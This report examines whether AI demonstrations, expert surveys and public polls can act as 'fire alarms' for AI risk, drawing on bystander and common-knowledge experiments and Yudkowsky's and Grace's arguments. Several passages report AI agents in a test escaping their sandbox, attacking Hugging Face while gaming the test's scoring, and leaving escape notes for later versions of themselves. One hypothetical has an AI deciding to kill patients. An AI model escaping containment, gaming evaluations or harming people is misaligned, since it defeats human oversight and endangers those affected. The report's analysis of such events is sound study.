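# Whether AI demonstrations and expert surveys can act as fire alarms for AI risk

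## What a fire alarm for AI risk would be

In discussions of AI safety, a fire alarm is a public signal that lets people act on the danger from advanced AI without embarrassment, because everyone knows that everyone else has noticed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the phrase this meaning in 2017. He argued that no advance before the final one would make people agree that it was time to act, so anyone waiting for such a signal would wait too long. Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts replied that people seldom escape dangers because of such alarms, and mostly do so because evidence and discussion build up. She argued that striking AI systems and survey results already contribute to this build-up.

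A person might watch an AI system write a working program from one sentence of instructions, or read that half of AI researchers give at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Whether this should change how seriously she takes the danger depends on how good the evidence is. Psychologists and pollsters can measure whether it actually does.

The 5% comes from the 2023 wave of a survey that AI Impacts has repeated since 2016. For that wave, Grace, Stewart and colleagues polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median rose to 10% in the next wave, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

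By that month the public could come across such numbers in a newspaper, without reading a survey. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that the leading firms were gambling with humanity's future. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%.

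### The terms

In this report, AI risk means the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does harm, and software that replaces a clerk may too, but neither is an AI risk by this definition. The distinction matters for reading surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI harm each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. Their examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, both far short of extinction.

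Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system could do a firm's accounts and draft its patents as well as specialists in each field, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go.

Smoke is evidence of danger, but people can still explain it away. Grace describes how she and her then boyfriend both smelled smoke at about three in the morning. She had already searched the house and seen that people on Twitter could smell it too, so she concluded, correctly, that the smoke was harmless and came from something large burning far away. People can dispute a survey median in the same way. Anyone who wants to discount the 5% can cite Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He declined to fill in the AI Impacts questionnaire, and in Scientific American's *AI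 Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* he objected that many of its questions start from an "existential-risk perspective".

When a fire alarm rings in an office, most of the staff suspect a drill or burnt toast and still leave, and nobody thinks less of them for it. The alarm may well be weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but on Yudkowsky's account it makes leaving socially acceptable. Grace doubts that real alarms work so neatly.

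A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe in which AI causes harm or nearly does. In July 2026, AI agents in a hacking test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and outside investigators traced the attack mainly to the agents trying to learn how the test's scoring worked and outwit it. Some readers will find that explanation reassuring, and others will think it describes the problem they fear. A warning shot can therefore be ambiguous, and it becomes a fire alarm only if people stop arguing about what it means.

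Two more terms concern what people believe about each other. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a manager emails each employee separately to say that the office will close at noon, they all know it, but each may wonder whether the others do. If she announces it to the whole room, it becomes common knowledge. Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most people privately hold a view and wrongly think that most others do not. For example, when a lecturer asks whether anyone is lost, most of the class may be lost, but nobody raises a hand, so each student concludes that the rest have followed. The standard laboratory case is a 1968 experiment in which students sat in a room that slowly filled with smoke.

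A published survey figure works more like the separate emails. The reader can learn from it what AI researchers privately think, which is useful if she had supposed that hardly any of them were worried. But she still won't know whether her colleagues have seen it, or what they would think of her for bringing it up.

### What "taking it seriously" can mean

There are at least four things to measure: the probability a person states, how worried they feel, how high the risk ranks among their other concerns, and what they do. In ordinary life, these don't always match. A nervous flyer knows that a crash is very unlikely but is still afraid, while most drivers fasten a seat belt without feeling any fear.

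Polls of the general public tend to measure stated probability in words instead of numbers. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% chose "somewhat" or "very" likely. In mid-September 2026, the research firm Public First put a similar question to 2,064 adults for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one. That adds up to 63%, but "moderate risk" is easier to choose than "somewhat likely", so the wording may explain as much of the gap between the polls as the eleven months between them.

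Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But in the same release, Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm other people.

Many AI researchers think AI has a sizable chance of causing a disaster, but few name this as their main worry. In the December 2024 wave, according to Portfolio, 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparable loss of human power. Asked in the same survey about particular scenarios for the next thirty years, 46% called a powerful AI with badly set goals a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for the spread of false information. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) put an open question to more than 4,000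 AI researchers, and according to Portfolio only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. The samples and methods differ, so the 3% does not refute the 51%. A researcher can also think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still mention a more immediate problem, such as fake videos, when asked what bothers them about AI.

Conduct is the hardest to interpret. Using a chatbot is weak evidence of indifference to AI risk, since one person giving up chatbots would barely reduce it. SmarterArticles nevertheless emphasizes that 85% of the chatbot users in the Yahoo poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, as if people who expected extinction should have stopped using them. Better measures would be whether people change jobs, donate, or vote because of AI risk, or whether companies delay products. Even these need careful interpretation. Coxon and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind both take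 AI risk seriously, but counting only resignations would miss Nanda, who has stayed. According to SMARTmania, he puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly lowers the risk.

Support for a slowdown falls somewhere between opinion and conduct. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% of respondents said slowing AI development would be a good thing. Respondents to the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* wanted to slow development but not stop it. Such answers require no sacrifice from respondents, so they count as opinions until someone acts on them.

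A signal can therefore change one of the four without changing the others, so a claim that some event "woke people up" means little unless it specifies which one changed. A survey figure might change the number a reader would give without changing how she feels or spends her week, while an unsettling conversation with a chatbot might frighten her without changing any number. The AI Impacts survey waves show a mild case of this. Between 2023 and December 2024 the median probability doubled, but the share of researchers who wanted a "much slower" pace of development rose only from 5% to 9%, and the field as a whole split evenly, with 34% for faster and 34% for slower.

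### A step against a slope

Yudkowsky and Grace also differ about how concern responds to signals. With a threshold effect, concern changes little until a signal passes a certain level, and then it jumps. A nudge is a signal that changes concern slightly, and its effect adds to those of earlier and later signals.

The table shows three invented examples of how the share of a population that worries about AI risk might change over five yearly polls. A startling event occurs between the second and third polls.

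| Poll | Step | Slope | Spike that fades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 60% | 55% | 66% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A researcher who has only the first poll and the last sees a rise of 20 points in every case, so she can't tell how much of it the event caused. Write the worried share as a + b·t + c·S, where a is the initial share, t is time in years, b is the steady yearly drift, S is 0 before the event and 1 after it, and c is the jump that the event caused. Two polls taken four years apart, one on each side of the event, differ by 4b + c. A difference of 20 fits a drift of 5 points a year with no jump, a jump of 20 with no drift, or a drift of 10 points a year with an event that *lowered* worry by 20. To separate drift from the event's effect, she needs at least two polls before the event, to estimate the drift, and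 several afterwards, to see whether the change lasts.

Real data often consist of only two measurements. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026. The share of American liberals with this concern rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The liberal share could have risen by six points a year or all at once last summer. Neither possibility explains why the conservative share stayed flat, since conservatives lived through the same three years of new AI systems. Politics might explain the difference, and two polls cannot rule that out.

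The AI Impacts forecasts of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people show why extra survey waves are useful. Researchers saw an even chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 wave and by 2042 in the December 2024 wave. Portfolio gives the dates from the waves between, which were 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The forecast therefore moved two years closer over the first six years, twelve over the next year, and five more by the end of 2024. This looks much more like a step than a steady trend, although the forecast kept moving afterwards at well above its old pace. The first and last waves alone would show only an average shift of a bit more than two years per year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, just before the large shift, but yearly waves can't separate its effect from that of everything else AI companies released in the same twelve months.

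Some jumps in the median estimate of extinction risk occur because people like to answer in round numbers, so their estimates bunch at 5% and 10%. AI Impacts warned in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that its median was close to the divide between the two. If 49 respondents in a hundred say 10% or more, the median can be 5%; if two more join them, it becomes 10%. This may explain most of the doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024. The average answer to the same question rose only from 16.2%, the 2023 figure in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3%, the 2024 figure in Portfolio. The share of researchers who gave at least 10% was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, according to the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and 51% across the wordings in 2024. A newspaper could truthfully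 report that the experts' median had doubled, and its readers would think many experts had changed their minds when few had.

All of this assumes that pollsters ask the same question of the same sort of people each time. The audience at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk* gave an average probability of 50.5% before the speakers had begun, about three times the researchers' average, and much of that gap must reflect who chooses to attend such an event. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In a different survey in December 2024, 34% preferred a slower pace, but the difference may come from the wording of the questions rather than a change in opinion.

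Frequent polls with fixed wording do better. Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans about AI's effect on society since March 2026. The share who called it negative was 36% in August and 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, after heavy news coverage of Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so chance alone could shift its figure by nearly three points either way. The question also covers every harm that people blame on AI, including lost jobs, so it is only a rough measure of concern about AI risk. Still, the results show no sign that the public changed its mind in a month.

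A sudden jump in polled concern would not be enough to show that a threshold exists, because a very large signal should produce a large response either way. Evidence for a threshold must also show that earlier, smaller signals had disproportionately little effect. If people have different thresholds, polled concern can rise smoothly even though each person changes their mind suddenly.

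## How people in groups respond to smoke and to alarms

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published the smoke experiment that Yudkowsky later used to explain why people ignore signs of danger. They piped white smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Some students were alone, some sat in groups of three in which nobody knew about the smoke beforehand, and others each sat with two actors who had been told to ignore it.

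Of 24 students who worked alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of three. In Yudkowsky's summary, which Grace quotes, the other five groups stayed put even when the smoke made them cough. According to Gizmodo's *Watch People Try to Act Cool in a Room Filling With Smoke*, students who had to open a window to breathe still didn't talk to anyone about the smoke. Of the ten students who sat with actors, one reported it.

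Someone reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups of three. If each member had been as likely to report it as a student who was alone, about 98% of the groups would have done so, because all three members would have stayed silent only 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 of the time, which is under 2%.

These samples are too small to give reliable percentages. At the 95% confidence level, three groups in eight is consistent with a true reporting rate anywhere from 9% to 76%, and one student in ten with a rate anywhere from below 1% to 45%. But company clearly held the students back, because the shortfall is too large to be due to chance. Even if the true rate for lone students was only 53%, the bottom of its own range, and company had no effect, five or more of the eight groups would stay silent in only about one in two thousand such experiments.

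When Latané and Darley asked the students afterwards, most of those who had stayed said they had decided it wasn't a fire, and they denied paying attention to the other people in the room. The denial is hard to believe, because the main difference between the sessions was who else was in the room.

### Why the groups stayed put

Psychologists have offered several overlapping explanations. The students may have been afraid of looking frightened, which Grace calls fear shame. They may have taken the others' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless. If all three do this while looking calm themselves, the result is pluralistic ignorance. They may also have taken less responsibility because they were in a group and assumed that someone else would step in, which FORRT's textbook chapter *Bystander Effect* calls diffusion of responsibility. Or they may have conformed, and kept writing because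 everyone else did.

Latané and Darley favoured the explanation that people don't see a stimulus as dangerous when those around them look relaxed. The students' claim that the smoke wasn't from a fire fits this, but a student who stayed to avoid embarrassment would also have had a motive to say afterwards that it looked like steam, so the interviews can't distinguish between the two explanations.

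Comparing the ordinary groups with the groups that included actors gives a little evidence against conformity as the explanation. Someone reported the smoke in 38% of the ordinary groups. If the members acted independently, each had about a 15% chance of reporting it, which is close to the 10% among students who sat with actors. People who were just as unsure as the participant therefore held him back about as much as two actors who were determined to do nothing, which is odd if students were copying a confident majority.

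In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) describe a more informative experiment, in which the bystanders could not see each other. Each participant sat alone in a room and discussed the problems of college life with other students over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and every voice except the participant's was a recording. One voice belonged to a student who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, called for help, choked and went quiet. The researchers timed how long the participant took to leave the room and find someone.

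Of the participants who believed that they alone could hear the seizure, 85% responded before the recording ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were. Diffusion of responsibility explains the drop, since nobody could have read calm in another person's face or copied what the others did.

Many of the silent participants were visibly anxious. Their hands trembled, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these participants had still not decided whether to act, and were torn between guilt about the victim and fear of making fools of themselves by overreacting. Lone participants presumably feared embarrassment too, but they had a stronger reason to act despite it because no one else could help.

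Diffusion of responsibility can't easily explain the smoke results, though. The table compares the chance that any one person responds with the chance that at least one person in the group does. The group figures for the seizure experiment are 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is each person's chance of responding and n is the number of bystanders. Darley and Latané also used this formula, which assumes that people act independently.

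| Experiment | Bystanders | One person's chance of responding | Chance that at least one responds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoke | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Smoke | 3 | about 15% (calculated) | 38% |
| Seizure | 1 | 85% | 85% |
| Seizure | 2 | 62% | 86% (calculated) |
| Seizure | 5 | 31% | 84% (calculated) |

In the seizure experiment, each person was less likely to help in a larger group, but there were more people who could help, and by the end of the recording these two effects had cancelled out. The victim still had to wait longer when the group was larger. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the fit, he had about a 50% chance of getting help from a lone bystander and no chance from a group of five. In the smoke experiment, where people could see each other, a whole group was much less likely to report the smoke than a single person was. Comparing the two experiments, I think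 the groups' worse result with smoke was probably due mostly to fear shame and to people taking each other's calm as evidence that they were safe.

The comparison is rough because students in one experiment faced a possible danger to themselves, while students in the other faced a danger to someone else. A cleaner design uses one-way video, so that a participant can either watch the others without being watched or be watched without seeing them.

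### Later studies

Researchers have repeated this comparison many times with other emergencies. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger et al., 2011) pooled experiments with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. An effect of that size would lower a 50% rate of helping to roughly 35%, a much smaller drop than the fall from 75% to 10% in the smoke experiment. The effect was also weaker when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of passive actors, and when they were not strangers, so experiments that use actors probably exaggerate the effect among colleagues.

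The bystander effect was also weaker in dangerous emergencies. Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006) had predicted this in *The unresponsive bystander*. In their experiment, people were less likely to help in company than alone when the danger was low, but about equally likely when it was high. One reason may be that people recognize a serious emergency faster, so they learn little from how calm others look. Another may be that a second bystander can be useful in a fight. The second reason doesn't obviously apply to a room with smoke, where nobody needs physical support to walk out.

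Films of the smoke experiment are weaker evidence than any of this. Grace links to a rerun in which a lone participant jumps up to investigate, while a participant among actors stays seated. It shows what the hesitation looks like, but a film-maker can leave out everyone who walked out at once, and a few people on camera are too few to show how common hesitation is. Gizmodo also notes that people now come to psychology experiments expecting tricks. Some already did in 1968, when 20 of 65 participants ticked a box after the seizure experiment to say that they had thought it "must be some sort of fake".

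### When the alarm rings

In the rerun that Grace describes, a fire alarm also rings, and the participant among actors still doesn't leave. She also cites a film in which people hear only an alarm. They wait, some growing more nervous, and several assume someone will come and lead them out if it matters.

Her other examples are everyday ones that people posted on Twitter within about a month in 2021, of alarms ignored in an airport, a hospital and a block of flats. One person had interrupted a meeting with representatives of the town fire marshal to tell everyone to leave, and even there people hesitated. Such posts show that people sometimes ignore alarms, but not how often, because hardly anyone posts about an alarm that everyone obeyed.

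The most serious case is the 1979 Woolworths fire, which killed ten people, all in the store's restaurant. Some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals, and others had to be dragged out. One of the films suggests the victims stayed because they hadn't paid their bills, but Grace isn't sure how well supported this is. The alarm may also have come too late, since the victims died close to the fire escape and had presumably tried to leave.

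These cases suggest that a bell works best when people already know what to do, from drills or from someone in charge. A person who hears only a bell still has to decide in front of her colleagues whether to leave. If a member of staff orders everyone out, she no longer has to justify leaving. The films fit this account, since the people in them were waiting for instructions, but they don't show how much difference instructions would have made. To measure that, researchers would have to run drills in similar buildings, some with a bell alone and some with staff or spoken announcements, and time how long people took to move.

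### Private, shared and common knowledge

Yudkowsky's explanation of alarms depends on common knowledge. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested whether people act differently when they have it. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they got only if the partner also chose to work together.

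Suppose two people can each earn $10 by working alone or $15 by working together, but someone who tries to cooperate with an unwilling partner gets nothing. Trying to cooperate is worth it only if the partner's chance of joining is above 10/15, or two thirds. A worker who knows that cooperation pays more also needs to think that her partner knows it and expects her to join.

The researchers told participants about the opportunity either separately, through a messenger, or all together, over a loudspeaker. When participants knew about the opportunity but not whether their partner did, only about 10% tried to cooperate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*. Many more tried after a public announcement. Private messages about what the partner knew prompted fewer attempts than the announcement, even though they gave participants some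 of the same information.

People also seem to recognize when an event is public. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) had participants read about two neighbours, Edward and Sally. In one version, both saw a car crash. In another, Sally's roommate told her about the crash and that Edward had seen it, but Edward did not know that she knew. Participants then rated their confidence in statements such as "Edward knows that Sally knows", with up to six layers of knowledge.

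For events that both characters had openly witnessed, average confidence was 87.7% for knowledge of the event itself and still 72.5% at six layers. When asked whether arbitrarily many layers would be justified, participants agreed 63.3% of the time for public events, but also mistakenly agreed 23.3% of the time when only one character knew about the other. People can therefore believe they have common knowledge when they don't.

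But common knowledge doesn't always lead to action. Thomas, Pinker and colleagues later ran an online game, described by the British Psychological Society, with more than 2,000 people. Participants imagined renting market stalls in groups of two or five, and that someone needed help from at least one of them. Helping had a cost, so each stallholder was best off if another helped. When everyone had common knowledge that help was needed, people in larger groups were less likely to volunteer, as in the seizure experiment.

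A simple model of such a game shows why. Suppose each person loses a quarter as much by helping as they would if nobody helped. A person is then indifferent between helping and waiting when the chance that all the others wait is also a quarter. With two people, each helps 75% of the time. With five, each helps only about 29% of the time. The chance that nobody helps rises from 6% to 18%, even though nobody in the model is embarrassed or mistaken about the danger.

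### From a smoky room to a slow danger

The experiments lasted only minutes, and the participants hardly talked. In the seizure experiment they couldn't talk to each other at all, and those who hadn't responded within three minutes of the seizure never did. But the participants learned nothing new while they waited. People who follow AI see new systems every few months and can argue about them in between, so those who dismissed early systems may still respond to later ones.

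Diffusion of responsibility probably applies to AI risk too, since it doesn't require people to see each other. Someone who reads about AI risk at home knows that researchers and governments have also heard about it, and may assume that they are dealing with it. They are also better placed to do so than she is.

It's less clear that people who seem calm are hiding worry. In the smoke experiment, the students who sat alone showed how people act without company. The nearest equivalent for AI is an anonymous survey, which researchers can answer without their colleagues watching. In such surveys, many researchers give AI risk a sizable probability, but few name it as their main worry. A researcher who never mentions it at work may therefore be hiding her concern, or may care more about something else. To test for pluralistic ignorance, pollsters would also need to ask researchers what they think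 their colleagues believe.

The value of common knowledge depends on the action. If every AI company would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, a public signal could help them as the loudspeaker helped participants. It would help much less if each company preferred to keep going while its rivals stopped. A researcher deciding whether to report an alarming test result is in much the same position as the stallholders. If she knows that the whole office has seen the result, she may wait for a colleague to report it.

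## The argument that no AI advance will be accepted as an alarm

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued against an unstated plan that he thought many AI researchers followed. AGI seemed far off to them, so they would wait until some event showed that it was near before working on its safety. He gave several largely separate reasons why no such event would come.

Yudkowsky argued from the smoke experiment that someone who hesitates when she sees smoke is worried about looking foolish, though she may think she is unsure whether there is a fire. He reasoned that if doubt were the cause, she would hesitate even more at a ringing alarm, which he regards as weaker evidence of fire than smoke. The ignored alarms that Grace collected weaken this comparison, but not his claim about smoke, which is the part he applied to AI.

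He also suggested a way for people to check their own motives. Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years and calls this too uncertain to act on. He would have her imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same 50% and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would seem easy in that case, uncertainty can't have been what stopped her, because the probability hasn't changed. The test works for things she can do alone, such as changing her research topic, but less well for a company that would slow down only if its rivals did.

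### Why experts may not see AGI coming

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, but three years later he oversaw the first one at the University of Chicago.

Yudkowsky chose Wright and Fermi because they were wrong, so their cases can't show how often inventors misjudge their own timing, but his argument doesn't require that. People also said flight was fifty years away when it really was, and he argues that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether it is close or decades away. Wright and Fermi didn't notice a difference, though they were better placed than almost anyone to do so.

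When an invention arrives depends on the best knowledge in the field, but most people judge the timing from their own average knowledge. On the day Fermi's reactor started running, a physicist outside the project could have thought that a reactor was decades away. AI companies sell much of what they build, so outsiders are probably less far behind today, but they are still behind. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, for example, the attack on Hugging Face involved a system that OpenAI had not released.

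Researchers also judge how far away AGI is by how hard their current work feels. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it takes for something the whole field could barely do to become a week's work for one computer science graduate. The most common answer was five. Leading researchers never feel this progress because companies pay them to work on whatever is still hard. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had to split atoms laboriously by bombarding them with particles, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from them as "moonshine".

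Yudkowsky's best-known evidence comes from a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered, much more tentatively than before. One suggested a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other suggested Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. AI systems had recently scored between 50% and 60% on these, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80% or 90% in two years. Within months, a new method reached about 70%.

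Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence did not come from any model of future progress. Anyone who can rule out AGI for decades, he argued, should be able to list smaller advances that won't happen within two years. That is true, but he had asked for the *least* impressive one, which is a much harder question. A panellist could safely have said that no AI would run a hospital within two years. A doctor can be sure that a newborn won't walk this month without knowing which week it will. The panel's silence therefore shows that they couldn't say how far AI would get in two years, but it is weak evidence that they had no grounds for thinking AGI was far off. Yudkowsky had better evidence for his conclusion in a survey where the typical forecast rose from 44 years to 121 when the question asked about occupations instead of tasks.

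### Why people can explain each feat away

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Some people had expected this to require real progress towards AGI. When they looked at how Deep Blue worked, they learned mostly that a computer could play chess superbly with methods of little use for anything else.

Yudkowsky argues that this was predictable. People are unsure how much intelligence each task requires, so the first impressive tasks that AI manages will tend to be those whose difficulty people had overestimated most. Suppose experts rate ten feats as equally hard, at 10 on some scale, but their true difficulties range evenly from 5 to 14. An AI with an ability of 5 will manage only the easiest. Anyone who trusts the experts will think AI has reached 10, until someone examines the system and finds that the feat was easier than it looked.

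People can always offer this explanation for a single feat, but it becomes less plausible as the feats add up. Once AI has managed nine of the ten, its ability must be at least 13, and only five of those nine feats were easier than the experts had thought. A sceptic who judges each feat separately and forgets the earlier ones could miss how weak the explanation has become.

AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, was harder to dismiss than Deep Blue. Yudkowsky thought it used fairly general methods, and he changed his own views because of it, but he still denied that it could be an alarm. He wrote that if we had records from a thousand Earths, we might find that AGI reliably follows about ten years after a computer becomes Go champion. We have only one Earth, so nobody knows whether it does, and anyone can still say that Go was just easier than it looked.

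### His three criteria in 2026

Leading AI scientists had published articles explaining why they thought AGI was far off. Yudkowsky inferred from these articles that the scientists would change their minds only if they saw for themselves how to build AGI with current tools, if their own work stopped feeling difficult, or if an AI system struck them as intelligent in ways that still seemed magical, for example in conversation. He expected all of these to happen too late to be useful.

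He mistakenly treated an AI that seemed smart in conversation as one that was already AGI. ChatGPT could hold a good conversation in 2022, and most researchers did not conclude that AGI had arrived. So AI met part of this criterion well before AGI, and some people did take it as an alarm. Holly Elmore writes in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation for the first time led her to quit her job in another field. Months later she founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI.

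The other two criteria have worked more as Yudkowsky expected. Researchers at the leading companies work on whatever their tools can't yet do easily, so their jobs still feel hard. They also disagree about whether current methods are enough to build AGI.

Yudkowsky also imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems can now hold such a conversation and at least draft papers, and sceptics point to other shortcomings instead. This is good evidence for his central claim that no advance will settle the matter. People who follow the subject closely still disagree enormously about the danger. One commenter on Elmore's post put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million, while Hubinger's estimate for AI alone is more than a million times higher.

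But several of his other expectations look wrong. He thought opinion on timing would probably stay about as unclear as it was in 2017 until very near AGI's arrival. Instead, the date by which surveyed researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task moved 19 years closer between 2016 and December 2024. He also expected that calling AGI ten years away would become acceptable only very soon before it arrived, if at all, but by 2026 people could say this without seeming eccentric.

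He also predicted that the heads of major AI groups would still be writing articles about the folly of worrying. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Statement on AI Risk, which named extinction as a danger. Even when he made the prediction, not all of them dismissed the worry. Common Dreams quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world".

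A defender of the essay could reply that AGI may be very near, which would make these changes the last-minute signs that Yudkowsky allowed for. Nobody can rule this out yet, but if AGI is still ten or twenty years away, opinion moved much earlier than he expected.

### Alarms that come too early

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), extended the argument in 2025 in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page called *The Lemoine Effect* is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, when the technology is still too weak to justify it, and that others rightly dismiss it but get used to doing so, which makes the alarm harder to raise again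 when the technology has improved.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is machine consciousness. For decades, science fiction treated a machine saying it has feelings as a moment everyone would notice. When chatbots trained on human writing began saying such things, AI companies instructed them to treat the question as open or not to bring it up. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine's claim to have feelings no longer surprises anyone, so a true claim would not stand out. They don't think those chatbots were conscious.

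They expect the same to happen with deception and attempted escapes. AI systems have already done both in tests, but in small, clumsy ways. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the supplement, they add that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. AI systems may therefore do nothing unmistakably alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous.

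Frequent releases could dull attention even without false alarms. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis, lists suddenness among the conditions for an effective warning, because people get used to gradual change. Police drones dropped tear gas in 2018 and again in 2024, which outraged people in the region but led to no lasting response. Each new AI model is somewhat better than the last, so the public may never stop to compare the newest with one from five years ago.

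The reaction to the Hugging Face attack supports part of this. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the replies its writer received on Bluesky after posting about a report that an OpenAI agent had left notes on how to escape the company's controls, apparently for later versions of itself. Some people replied that the whole affair was a marketing stunt. Others said that software has no intentions, or that the system was only imitating the hacker stories in its training data. These are replies to one journalist on a site that he describes as hostile to unpopular views, so they are weak evidence about the wider public. They do show that even a real attack on a company leaves room for dispute.

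These replies are weaker evidence for the Lemoine effect. People who say that software has no intentions could say so about the first incident or the fiftieth. The marketing reply fits the effect better, since someone who has seen AI companies exaggerate before may assume they are doing it again. However, the reaction grew stronger in August, after outside researchers published a 91-page report on the attack. Platformer describes a wave of shocked messages within hours. If people had got used to such news, a second round should have had less effect.

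To test the Lemoine effect properly, researchers could show one group an early alarm that turns out to be false, show another group nothing, and then give both the same serious warning. If the effect is real, the first group should be less worried by that warning than the second.

### Whether people would read a warning shot correctly

Gwern Branwen, an essayist on AI, argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" (quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*). By definition, a near miss does little harm, so people can take it as evidence of either danger or safety. After the Hugging Face attack, Uncharted Territories' *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (2026) asked whether people should be more afraid because an AI had escaped, or less afraid because they were still alive.

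An event that kills people would be harder to dismiss, but the public might still blame the wrong thing. Elmore imagines an AI that manages intensive care machines and decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. News of the deaths would arrive one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, and by the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have stopped following the story.

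Even people who correctly understand an AI disaster could respond to it in the wrong way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that any AI that fails visibly is probably too weak to be the kind they fear most. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend against the next one. They cite the American invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks as an example of a shock leading to drastic action against a largely unrelated target. Some officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government and used the attacks as an excuse. A minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if politicians who wanted a ban were ready.

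Soares (2022) argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* that if governments would not ban risky virus research after Covid, they were unlikely to restrain AI, which has far more money behind it. Daniel Kokotajlo replied on the forum LessWrong that Covid is only one example, and that governments are so large and erratic that they can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one.

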